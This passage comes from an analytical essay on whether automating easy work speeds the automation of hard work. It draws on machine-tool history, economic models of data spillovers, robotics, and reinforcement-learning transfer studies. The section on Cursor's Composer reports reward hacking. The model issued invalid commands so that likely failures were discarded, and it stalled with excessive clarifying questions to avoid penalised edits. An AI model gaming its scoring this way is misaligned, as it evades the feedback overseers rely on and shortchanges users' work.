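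This is the best historical support for premise 5, but it only partly fits an easy-to-hard order. MacLeod and Nuvolari describe Rosenberg's toolmakers as learning from demanding customers and then improving the tools they sold to less demanding ones. Grinding did move from light sewing machine parts to heavy crankshafts. But gunmaking was one of the hardest places to start, because the army wanted parts precise enough for soldiers to swap between rifles.

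### Who paid for the early machines

Saving money was not the only reason gunmakers developed these tools. Trebat argues in *Technological Advance and the "Military-Industrial Complex" in Early America* that the US War Department paid for the basic inventions and spread them for decades before consumer markets were large enough to support mass production. If Trebat is right, the history supports premise 5 and weakens premise 3, because know-how reached other industries from work that the government subsidised for military reasons.

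During the American Civil War, know-how moved in the opposite direction, from civilian industry to gunmaking. The federal armoury at Springfield raised its output from 14,000 firearms in 1861 to 276,000 in 1864. Thomson (2008), in *The Continuity of Wartime Innovation*, found that the armoury bought machine tools from 35 firms, many of which had specialised in textile machinery, locomotives or presses. The Providence Tool Company, a hardware maker, admitted that it began in "complete ignorance" of the work, but within two years it was making nearly every part of a rifle. Thomson distinguishes universal mechanical knowledge, which let machinists move between industries, from knowledge specific to one industry, which was hard to use elsewhere.

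Specialist toolmakers were only one source of invention. Of the lathe patents whose use Thomson could trace, 42 per cent belonged to companies that used the lathes to make their own products, such as screws, watches or harvesters. More than half of the other patents by inventors at those companies were unrelated to machine tools. The specialists' share of lathe patents grew from 26 per cent in 1846–1865 to 69 per cent in 1910–1921, so Rosenberg's account fits the later period better.

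Rosenberg and a co-author later argued that specialisation and convergence were distinctively American and made American engineering more inventive. A. E. Musson replied that Britain led in steam engines, locomotives, textile machinery and machine tools until at least the 1860s, and that it already had a well-established, separate machine-making industry by the 1840s. MacLeod and Nuvolari point out that Musson nevertheless accepted Rosenberg's general account of how the industry developed. If the same process happened in two countries with different conditions, it probably depended more on operations that industries shared than on anything peculiar to America.

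Mechanical skill also seems to have mattered in the British Industrial Revolution. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares English counties from the 1760s to the 1830s and finds that industry grew where wages were initially low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little of this growth.

### Why companies invest too little in shared technology

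Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built a formal model of this kind of history in 1995, in the paper that introduced the term "general purpose technology". In their model, one industry makes a core technology of quality z, such as the semiconductor. Many other industries use it, and each chooses how much to invest in its own inventions, T. The central assumption is that improving the core technology makes investing in these inventions more valuable, and vice versa, so ∂²Π/∂z∂T > 0, where Π is a user industry's profit. Better chips make it more worthwhile to design a new hearing aid or computer, and more such products make it more worthwhile to improve the chips.

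The makers of a technology and the industries that use it both invest too little. Suppose a better chip would be worth $8 million to each of ten industries that redesign their products around it. Competition from older chips prevents the chipmaker from charging each industry more than $3 million, so each industry keeps $5 million before redesign costs. Developing the chip costs $24 million, and a redesign costs $4 million in seven of the industries and $6 million in the other three.

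The three industries with expensive redesigns decline, because each would spend $6 million to keep $5 million. The chipmaker then expects only $21 million from the other seven, so it cancels the chip. If all ten industries had taken part, the total gain after all costs would have been $10 million. Each of the three ignored both the chipmaker's revenue and the benefit to the other seven. Even without those three, the chip would have been worth making, since the other seven would together have gained $56 million at a total cost of $52 million.

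Automating easily programmed jobs can improve automation technology, but by less than it could, because companies have little reason to invest for the benefit of other industries. A wholesaler will automate its invoices if that saves it money, but it won't spend more just because the project would also improve software for hospitals. A large customer that commits in advance can help solve this problem, roughly as the War Department did for gunmaking machinery.

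The model would work just as well if a government or a wealthy customer paid for a hard application at the start, so it does not imply that easy applications come first. It also assumes that the core technology improves in ways every user can benefit from, which premise 5 has to establish.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, concluded that computing followed Rosenberg's pattern in markets where the main customers are technologists, because suppliers and customers there can treat a problem as purely technical, as they can in machine tools. Commercial markets, where computing has created most of its value, did not follow the pattern. Business systems require knowledge of both the business and computers, and the difficulty of combining the two kinds of knowledge changes where knowledge accumulates and how widely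 companies share it.

Programmers who use coding software can tell its developer exactly what went wrong, and the fix usually helps other programmers. A clerk at a wholesaler can report that the software paid the wrong amount, but the cause may be a private arrangement with one supplier, and knowing about it wouldn't help other companies. Bresnahan's analysis therefore suggests that office automation will produce weaker spillovers than its volume implies, at least where each company's work depends on its own arrangements.

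### Industrial robots

Factory robots are the clearest case of successful automation that did not lead to the automation of harder jobs for decades. General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in New Jersey in 1961, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a machine. Car companies later used robots to weld and paint bodies. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 3,000 industrial robots in use in 1973 and more than four million in 2023.

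That is more than ten doublings, which under Wright's 20 per cent rule would cut costs by nearly 90 per cent. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robot prices in six rich countries roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by about 80 per cent after allowing for better quality. Robots also spread from cars to electronics, metalworking and food packing. Yet in the 2000s a typical robot still repeated a stored movement, as a Unimate did.

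Rosenberg's account helps explain why. These industries shared the operation of moving a tool or a part along a fixed path, and robot makers became very good at it. Tidying a house requires a machine to recognise objects it has never seen, grasp them without crushing them and recover when something slips. Welding robots faced none of these problems, because engineers built fixtures that held each car body in the right place. As with Langlois's railway tracks, simplifying the surroundings made the work easy to automate, but it also gave robot makers no reason to learn about vision or touch.

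Robot programs did not build on one another. A technician typically taught a robot by moving its arm through each position and recording the result. When a car factory changed models, a technician had to rewrite much of the program, and the program was no use to a bakery. The specialist firms that installed the robots each knew a good deal about their own customers' production lines, but they had no common program to which they could add what they had learned. The robots also kept almost no record of their movements that could train an AI model, and such records are now one of the main things that automated work in one industry can pass on to another.

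These failures suggest a more exact version of premise 5. Automating an easy task helps with a hard one if both tasks share the obstacle that makes the hard one hard. Making rifles and making bicycles both required cutting hard metal accurately, so solutions passed between the two industries. Car welding and housework both need a strong, reliable arm, but other obstacles kept robots out of kitchens.

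### Learned robot models

Since 2023, developers have increasingly replaced stored movements with trained models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers can train one model on recordings from many machines and jobs, which gives robotics the common component it lacked.

The Open X-Embodiment project of 2023 gives direct evidence that pooling data helps. Google DeepMind and more than 20 partner institutions combined over a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data, a model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the laboratories' own methods. In laboratories with plenty of data, that model had no advantage, but a larger one did. The formula for learning by doing also predicts that newcomers gain most from other people's experience.

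These models have also been used for the kind of work Moravec expected robots to do by 2010. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a model, π0.5, that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 2.4 per cent of its training examples were recordings of mobile robots doing such chores, and the rest came from other robots, images and text. The model still made frequent mistakes, but a robot that replays stored movements could not have attempted the task.

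The learned models therefore strengthen the case for premise 5, because a lesson from one robot can now improve another. They do much less to support premise 4, because most of the recordings came from people steering robots in laboratories. Sixty years of factory robots contributed cheap and reliable arms, but the missing ability to recognise objects and follow instructions came from another industry's models, which were trained on text and pictures. For example, Google DeepMind built its 2025 robot model, Gemini Robotics, on Gemini 2.0, whose customers mostly wanted help with writing, code and images.

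Automating easy work may still have contributed to automating hard work, if earnings from office software helped pay for the models that robots now use. That route has little to do with the order in which Moravec expected robots to advance. It also depends on whether a single model can apply skills learned from text or pictures to physical work.

Companies have begun to gain some practical knowledge from the paid work of robots controlled by machine learning. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, placing them in fixtures where conventional robots welded them. The forearm was the part that failed most often, so the company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, which it also intends for homes.

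## Data produced by automated work

Figure's engineers had to turn what they learned at the BMW factory into a better design themselves. Automated work can also improve machines more directly by producing records, such as the wholesaler's corrected invoices, that developers use to train the next model. These data have some advantages over know-how because any number of developers can use copies at once and the data remain when an engineer leaves.

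The argument works only if easy tasks produce useful data (premise 4) and those data help with harder tasks (premise 5).

### A formal model of the data channel

Three economists at MIT have written the closest thing to a formal version of the argument. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe an economy in which either people or machines can do each task, and machines improve at a task as data accumulate. The output of a task is

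output = h × L + m × K,

where L is the number of workers on the task, K is the number of machines, h is what one worker produces and m is what one machine produces. Workers and machines can each do the whole task, so firms use whichever costs less per unit of output. If a worker costs w and a machine costs r, machines take over once r/m is no higher than w/h.

Data affect m, which differs from task to task:

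m = f × A^η, with η between 0 and 1.

A is the task's effective data, f measures how much the task gains from data, and η (eta) sets how quickly the gains diminish. If η is 1/2, a machine needs four times the data to become twice as productive. The formula comes from research on language models, whose errors fall predictably as training data grow. Farboodi and colleagues assume that a machine's productivity is the inverse of its error rate, possibly raised to some power, and they call that assumption substantial. They suggest that f is high for tasks whose results are easy to verify and low for long tasks that rarely give a clear sign of success.

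The stock of data on a task, D, equals the initial stock plus everything the economy has since produced of that task. Effective data for task i add up the stocks of all tasks, each with its own weight:

A_i = Σ_j W(i,j) × D_j.

The spillover weight W(i,j) measures how much a unit of data on task j helps a machine do task i. Farboodi and colleagues do not specify the weights because researchers still disagree about how well AI systems transfer skills from one kind of work to another.

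In this model, both human and machine output add to the data. A surgeon whose operations are filmed adds to the data on surgery and so helps to train a replacement. Some employers have begun to collect data by recording their workers. Farboodi and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Meta would record employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose the economy has only two tasks, entering invoices and settling disputes with suppliers. A worker and a machine cost the same, and those prices never change, so firms use whichever produces more. A person produces 5 units of either task. A machine's productivity is the square root of its effective data. There are 100 units of data on invoices and 4 on disputes, so without any spillover between the tasks, a machine produces 10 units of invoice entry and 2 of dispute settlement. Firms therefore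 automate invoice entry and leave disputes to people.

A machine matches a person at handling disputes once it has 25 units of effective data. It therefore needs the equivalent of 21 more units from the invoice data.

| Share of invoice data that helps with disputes | Effective data on disputes | Output of one machine | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | People |
| A tenth | 4 + 10 = 14 | About 3.7 | People, until there are about 210 units of invoice data |
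| A quarter | 4 + 25 = 29 | About 5.4 | Machines |

A small difference in spillover can therefore decide whether machines take over the hard task now or much later. The delay also depends on how fast data arrive. Suppose the clerks' work on disputes adds one unit of data a year, and invoice software adds ten. With no spillover, machines would take over disputes after 21 years, using only the clerks' data. With a spillover of a tenth, they would do so after five and a half years. If nobody recorded how the clerks settled disputes, machines would have only the spillover data and would take 11 years.

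In this example, automating invoices brings the automation of disputes forward by more than 15 years, consistent with the argument. But disputes could also be automated without automating invoices first, provided someone keeps recording how people handle them.

### Full, partial and slow automation

The full model has a continuous range of tasks, and wages and machine prices change as automation spreads. When data help only with the task that produced them, the outcome depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task's output for another's. The wholesaler cannot make up for unsettled disputes by typing more invoices, so σ between those two tasks is low.

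If σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually do almost every task. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, displaced workers move into the tasks that remain. More people doing each of those tasks produce more data on them, until machines can do them too. Automating easy tasks can thus indirectly speed up the automation of hard ones, even without any spillover of data.

If σ is greater than 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how much they gain from data, automation stops before it covers every task. Firms concentrate their machines on the tasks with the most data, those tasks produce still more data, and the gap widens. Firms may even stop using machines for some tasks they had already automated. In the simulations, η is 0.2, so the threshold for σ is 5. In the two-task example, the square root means η is 0.5, so the threshold would be 2.

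Spillovers remove this limit if every task can receive data from every other, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks that is neither too long nor too weak. For example, data on invoices might help machines match delivery notes, and data on matching might help them handle disputes. Farboodi and colleagues prove that under these conditions machines eventually do almost everything, regardless of σ, η and the economy's initial data.

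This is the argument's strong conclusion in mathematical form, but it depends on a demanding condition. The proof would not apply if a sizeable group of tasks, such as those that depend on touch, received no useful data from the others. Whether real tasks are connected depends on facts about AI systems that the proof does not establish.

Even when tasks are connected, automation can stay in one part of the economy for a long time. Farboodi and colleagues divide tasks into a core, such as software, which starts with plenty of data and has strong spillovers among its tasks, and a periphery, which receives little spillover from the core. Machines take over the core first and reach the periphery much later, partly because data reach it slowly.

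Stronger spillovers within the core can delay automation of the periphery. As machines become more productive in the core, firms compete for them and their price rises relative to wages. Suppose a machine in the two-task example cost twice as much as a worker. It would have to produce 10 units of dispute settlement instead of 5, which takes 100 units of effective data. With a spillover of a tenth, the economy would need 960 units of invoice data before automating disputes, instead of 210. In the model, this delay occurs only if σ is above 1. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a more productive core makes it easier to automate the periphery.

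Progress has been faster in coding than elsewhere, which looks like a core and a periphery. But code is also unusually easy to verify, and that would produce the same pattern without the model's effects on machine prices.

The last stage is slow. When σ is below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do eventually declines in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so people's share halves each time t grows 16-fold. If people still did 10 per cent of tasks after ten years, they would do 5 per cent after 160. With η at 1/2, they would reach 5 per cent after 20 years. Machines could do the remaining tasks, and might even be far more productive at them than people. But the number of machines would be limited, and their price would rise so much relative to wages that using people would still be cheaper.

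In the simulations, spillovers made automation happen earlier but did not change this long-run pace, much as pooled learning in the last section gave industries a one-time saving.

### The assumptions behind these results

The slow ending depends on a fixed number of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues keep the same data rule but let people save and invest in more machines, output grows without limit within a finite time and machines take over all the work. More machines produce more data, which makes each machine more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines.

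The model also assumes that tasks never change, so data never lose value. At a company like DEC, whose products kept changing, examples from old orders would soon have become outdated. Machines in the model also improve without limit as data accumulate, so they eventually surpass humans at any task with a growing stock of data. In practice, machines may never reach human level at some tasks. Farboodi and colleagues reply that a machine's cost per unit of output matters more than its absolute skill, and that this cost could fall just as far if machines became cheap. But cheap machines don't help if they cannot do the task at all. For that case, Farboodi and colleagues offer a version of the model in which machines produce nothing until data pass a threshold, and they expect developers to pay people to supply the missing data.

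The two-task example may depend most on how data combine. The model adds together data from different tasks, so enough invoice data can make up for a shortage of dispute data. In an appendix, Farboodi and colleagues consider tasks that need several kinds of data at once. In the extreme case, the scarcest kind limits output. The dispute software would then stay at 2 units of output however many invoices the company processed, because it would still have only 4 units of dispute data. The six missing boxes at the wholesaler resemble this case, since no number of typed invoices would show what the driver brought back later.

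Finally, all producers share their data for free. That makes the model a best case for spillovers between companies.

### Retraining a coding model on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that sells an AI programming tool, uses data from the tool to improve its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from users' sessions. It turns the users' reactions into scores and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

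Cursor already trains Composer in simulated workplaces. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but it is much harder to copy the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes direction and judges the result. Data from real use include this behavior, which is a good reason to think that automated work can supply training data that simulations cannot.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many update cycles produced these modest gains, so the model's rate of improvement cannot be worked out from the five-hour update cycle. They also note that the scores are noisy, so each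 update needs a lot of data.

Training on users' reactions also rewarded behaviour that users didn't want. Composer issues commands to read files and run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts were discarded instead of counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting these attempts as failures.

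In the other case, part of the score depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the scoring never discouraged asking too many. The model would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the scoring. An invoice reader could likewise learn to pass every difficult invoice to a clerk if the wholesaler's vendor scored it only on the entries it made.

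Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to catch in real use. A model that exploits the scoring in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas customers who need the work done will complain. This is plausible for programmers, who soon see whether their code runs, but less reassuring for accounting, where a mistake may go unnoticed until the audit.

Composer gets only a small part of its ability from users' reactions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. For some of these tasks, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working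 program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests show whether it has succeeded. Cursor can make such tasks without customers, but it needs real programs to start from.

Cursor also uses real work to decide what to measure. Its internal benchmark consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. A typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and has a much shorter description. Such a benchmark needs far less data than training does, but that data would be hard to get without people using the tool.

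All of these gains are in programming. Cursor is considering training versions of Composer for single organisations on the habits of their own programmers, which would make the feedback stronger but narrower. In 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor, opening a route to other kinds of work. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* puts the price at $60 billion. The first model the two companies built together, Grok 4.5, is for office work as well as coding, and its successor was also trained on computer-aided design.

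Before the purchase, Cursor said it was training a larger model with its new partner on their "combined data". But Cursor (2026) emphasised access to computing power when it announced that the deal was complete. Neither announcement measures how much Grok improved at tasks other than programming because of data from programmers, which is the evidence premise 5 would need.

### Police contracts and commercial software

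Better evidence that data from one use can be put to another comes from China, where police forces hire private firms to run facial recognition on video from street cameras. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to an official register of new software. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

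The researchers called a police contract "data-rich" if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median at the time of the award, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared firms' software releases before and after their first police contract. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a gain of 20.2 per cent on their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government, a gain of 51.9 per cent. The commercial products might include software that follows shoppers through a store.

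Every firm in this comparison had a police contract, so the money and prestige of a contract cannot easily explain the difference. The two groups had released software at similar rates before their contracts. The effect also remained when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the firms' age and funding, the size of the contracts and local income, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. Firms with data-rich contracts wrote more software for storing and managing large data sets, which suggests learning by doing. Adjusting for this hardly changed the result, so the data themselves probably caused much of the effect.

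A program sorted the products by intended customer and agreed with human labels only about 72 per cent of the time, but the result did not change when the researchers counted only the products it had classified with more confidence. A count of products is a poor measure of their quality, so the researchers looked separately at major releases and at software that analyses video, the most demanding kind of facial recognition, and found that data-rich contracts led to more of both.

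The result is strong evidence that data from one task can help the same firm automate a very similar one. The firms recognised faces for the police and then for shops. Their automation didn't create the data, since police cameras were already recording the streets and the contracts gave the firms access to the recordings. As with gunmaking machinery in nineteenth-century America, a government paid for the early work and commercial products benefited.

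### Driverless cars

Farboodi and colleagues name self-driving cars as an industry that already accumulates data as it produces output. Each journey adds recordings of roads, weather and other drivers. By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Tesla has collected recordings from its customers' cars since the 2010s. If data from one job were enough to automate others, driving should have produced some of the clearest examples.

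Data from self-driving cars have helped to automate more driving. A company can use recordings from one city to prepare for the next, since pedestrians and traffic lights are similar in both. Automating a different kind of vehicle has been harder. Waymo also tried to automate lorries, but in 2023 it put most of that work on hold to concentrate on taxis.

Beyond driving, the best-known test is Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In 2022 Tesla's engineers showed that they had moved much of the vision software from the cars to the robot, but most of the driving recordings didn't carry over, so they had to collect new training data. The cars' cameras had recorded roads from a moving vehicle, while the robot needed to see factory floors, boxes and its own hands. The driving recordings also contained no information about how hard to grip a cup.

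General models have helped with driving, as they have with robots. In 2024 Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving system called EMMA on Google's Gemini, a model trained mostly on material other than driving data. In the economic model's terms, the weights from general text and images to driving appear to be larger than the weights in the opposite direction.

The clearest gain outside driving came from hardware. Car companies bought large numbers of lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and the sensor makers now sell cheap versions for robot lawnmowers. This is the kind of learning by doing that Wright measured in aircraft factories, and it would have happened even if the cars had recorded no data.

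Nobody seems to have measured directly how much driving data improve models for other work, so this judgement rests mainly on what companies chose to do. Tesla and Waymo both had strong reasons to reuse their driving data, so their limited reuse of it is informative. Ownership may also explain some of the limited reuse. In 2019 Waymo released some of its recordings to researchers, but the licence prohibits commercial use, so a maker of delivery robots could not build a product on them.

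### Whether the data reach the developer

Data from automated work are useful for training only if the company that trains the AI model can get them. In the economic model, everyone shares data. In practice, access depends on contracts, which protect the data of the customers who have the most work to automate.

GitHub, a Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, offers an AI assistant called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company has used individual subscribers' prompts, code snippets and Copilot's suggestions to train AI models since 24 April 2026, unless they opt out. This does not apply to business and enterprise customers. GitHub can share individual subscribers' data with Microsoft for the same purpose, but not with outside AI companies for their own training.

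According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of anyone who turns on "Privacy Mode", but may train on the code, prompts and edits of anyone who turns it off. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor does not seem to have changed this, since ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, recorded the same terms in September 2026.

Zed, which makes a code editor, has a contract that bars both Zed and its AI providers from training on customers' data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to discard the text after answering when their models are used through Zed's own service. A programmer who doesn't opt in could therefore use these models through Zed for years without giving the companies any training data.

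All of these companies sell tools for programmers, who are often willing to share code. The wholesaler has more reason to refuse to share its data, because its invoices show what it pays each supplier and a competitor may use the same software. Its contracts may also require it to keep prices secret. A hospital or a law firm would have even stronger duties of confidentiality.

The two-task example illustrates how customers' refusals to share data could prevent automation. Suppose only a fifth of customers let the vendor train on their invoices, leaving it with 20 units of data instead of 100. A machine then produces about 4.5 units of invoice entry, less than a person's 5, so even the easy task stays with people. If η were 0.2, as in the simulations, losing four-fifths of the data would cut a machine's productivity by only about 28 per cent. But when returns diminish that quickly, extra data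 from automated work also add little, which weakens the feedback.

Keeping each company's data separate has a similar effect. Suppose four vendors share no data, and each holds a quarter of the total, or 25 units on invoices and 1 on disputes. If a quarter of the invoice data helps with disputes, each vendor's machine has 7.25 units of effective data and produces about 2.7 units of dispute settlement. With all the data in one place, a machine would produce 5.4 units and take over the task.

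Competing vendors have little reason to pool their data because, like the industries in the chip example, each ignores the benefit to the others. Farboodi and colleagues find a related problem even when all data is shared. In their simplified economy with no workers, firms choose tasks for their immediate return and ignore the value of the data produced. When σ is below 1/η, a planner who counted that value would at first put more machines than firms do on the tasks with little data.

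Developers can get around some of these limits. They can watch their own employees work, as Meta planned to do, or hire experts to produce examples. They can buy a company that has users, although the users' privacy settings may still restrict what the buyer can train on. Customers can also tell developers what went wrong without handing over any records.

A vendor can still train a private version of its software for a customer that won't share its data, as Cursor is considering doing for single organisations. The wholesaler's corrections would then improve its own invoice reader, and perhaps the software's handling of disputes if the two tasks have enough in common, but they wouldn't help hospitals or insurers.

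## Whether skill learned in one kind of work carries over to others

Training a model on the wholesaler's corrected invoices helps it with supplier disputes only if skill in one kind of work carries over to the other. Researchers can test for this by training a model on some tasks and comparing its scores, before and after, on a kind of task it was not trained on. Such experiments estimate something close to the spillover weights that Farboodi and colleagues left unspecified.

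### Mechanize's hypothesis

The most ambitious version of premise 5 comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training environments. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, they observed that reinforcement learning tended to produce models that were very good at the tasks they had practised and much worse at anything different. They blamed the data rather than the training method, because the environments of the time were crude imitations of a workplace. For example, the connection to the office chat program Slack had no search or notifications, and most environments did not let several agents work together.

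A month later, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, the founders (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compared this situation with that of language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Developers had previously trained a model on general text and adapted it separately to each task. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of varied text and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. The founders predicted that practice in thousands of varied environments would likewise produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

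Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer, practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes a problem. They calculated that models would need roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks for developers to use as much computing on reinforcement learning as on training with text. They proposed getting these tasks from existing software. A model would receive a detailed description of a program and write a new one that behaves identically, and a computer can check the result automatically. The plan starts with work that is easy to verify and relies on the skill carrying over to other kinds of work.

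Neither essay reports an experiment, and Mechanize profits if AI developers believe they need more environments. Even its founders did not expect copying software to lead to full automation by itself, because a model that writes programs expertly may still be poor at management and at planning outside software.

The hypothesis combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that skill carries over from practised to unpractised work. The other is that variety causes this carryover, so a model gains more general skill by practising many kinds of work than by putting the same effort into a few.

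### Office practice and software repairs

The most direct test of carry-over appeared in August 2026 in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 363 tasks in 27 categories, such as editing spreadsheets, searching the web, scheduling and managing files. None of the categories involved software engineering. All the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

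A typical request is to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The model has to find the contracts, convert monthly and annual prices to the same basis, check how much staff use each product, and identify any rarely used products that support something important. Successful attempts at the training tasks usually took 30 to 40 rounds of using software tools.

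The model first trained by imitating 3,000 highly rated attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, because on its own it completed too few tasks to learn much from being scored. It then practised all 363 tasks by reinforcement learning, with a program scoring each attempt by the share of the task's requirements it met.

On 40 held-out office tasks, the success rate rose from 10.0 to 27.5 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects, it rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. Scores on two outside tests of tool use rose by 9.6 and 3.5 points.

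The gain in the software comparison amounts to about 42 of the 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Ritchie and colleagues give no margin of error, but these counts imply one of nearly 3 points either way, so luck with particular tasks probably does not explain the whole gain. That margin does not cover differences between training runs, and the researchers did only one run. The office counts are also slightly inconsistent, because a success rate of 27.5 per cent on 40 tasks is 11 tasks, but the paper analyses 12 that the model newly solved.

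The trained model also worked differently on the software tasks:

| Behaviour on software tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a standard software test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts with further edits after a test had passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of retrieved text that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Files changed that the official solution also changed, on average | 2.69 | 3.08 |
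| Lines of code added, on average | 415.5 | 111.7 |

Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to keep the overall goal in mind and check its work against the facts. In one office task, it had to reconcile a library's history books with records in several files. The original model worked from a partial list of 44 books and never checked whether the list was complete. The trained model compared two versions of the spreadsheet and confirmed that both contained the same 347 history authors. In a software task, the original model moved some functions and checked that they existed in their new location, but left other parts of the program calling them at the old one. The trained model searched for those calls and updated them.

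The researchers chose these examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples show how the model improved but not how common each kind of improvement was. They used another AI model to trace where each failed attempt went wrong, then checked its reports by hand. They acknowledge that they tested one base model and did not train a copy on the same amount of software work for comparison. They also could not separate the effect of long, complicated tasks from general gains in persistence, following instructions or using tools.

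The paper also gives no scores for the model after the first stage of training, so some of the gain may come from imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from practice at office work. Kimi K2.6's approach to tasks may itself come partly from training on code.

Premise 5 requires skill learned in easy work to carry over to hard work. Fixing software is among the easiest kinds of work to verify. Surge's experiment shows that practice can help with work on a very different subject, but it does not show that practice can help with work that is hard to verify.

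### Training in one environment and testing in others

Studies that train a model in one environment and test it in several others show the losses more clearly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in each of five environments: an online shop, a quiz with a search engine, a household described in text, a crafting game based on Minecraft, and a simple grid world in which the model follows instructions.

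After practising in one environment, the smaller model scored an average of about 51 points higher there, and the larger model about 41 points higher. In the other four environments, the average gains were 3.32 and 3.44 points, less than a tenth as much.

The individual results varied widely. Practice at the quiz raised the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Practice in the grid world lowered the shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and the model seems to have learned to rely on that list, which the shop doesn't provide. Across both models, scores fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of training and test environments.

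Xi and colleagues also ran an experiment that is much more encouraging for the argument. They split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded, then trained a copy of the model on only the easy ones. Its score on the hard tasks rose by an average of about 40 points across the five environments, compared with about 45 when a copy was trained on the hard tasks themselves. Training on easy tasks was therefore nearly as useful as training on hard ones when the tools, rules and setting stayed the same. Training on the easy tasks first and then the hard ones usually worked best.

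For the wholesaler, this suggests that software could learn a lot about awkward invoices from standard ones, but not necessarily about disputes.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta found that training a model in one environment usually lowered its scores in others. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments: a shop, a household, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They used two starting versions of the model and repeated each experiment three times. In 16 of 18 combinations, the model's score in an environment where it had not trained fell below its starting level. The starting version that had first learned from worked examples lost about 4.4 points on average in these environments and gained about 36 in the one where it trained.

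Liu and colleagues' results may be worse than those of Xi and colleagues partly because of forgetting. The original model scored near zero in the shop and the laboratory, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some training in both. Some of the later losses were in skills it had only just learned. Farboodi and colleagues' model would represent such losses with a negative spillover weight.

Liu and colleagues found that the environments that did less harm to other skills tended to give the model more information to sort through at each step and to require longer plans, though four environments are too few to establish a rule. Realism did not explain the difference, since Sokoban did less harm than the more realistic household environment.

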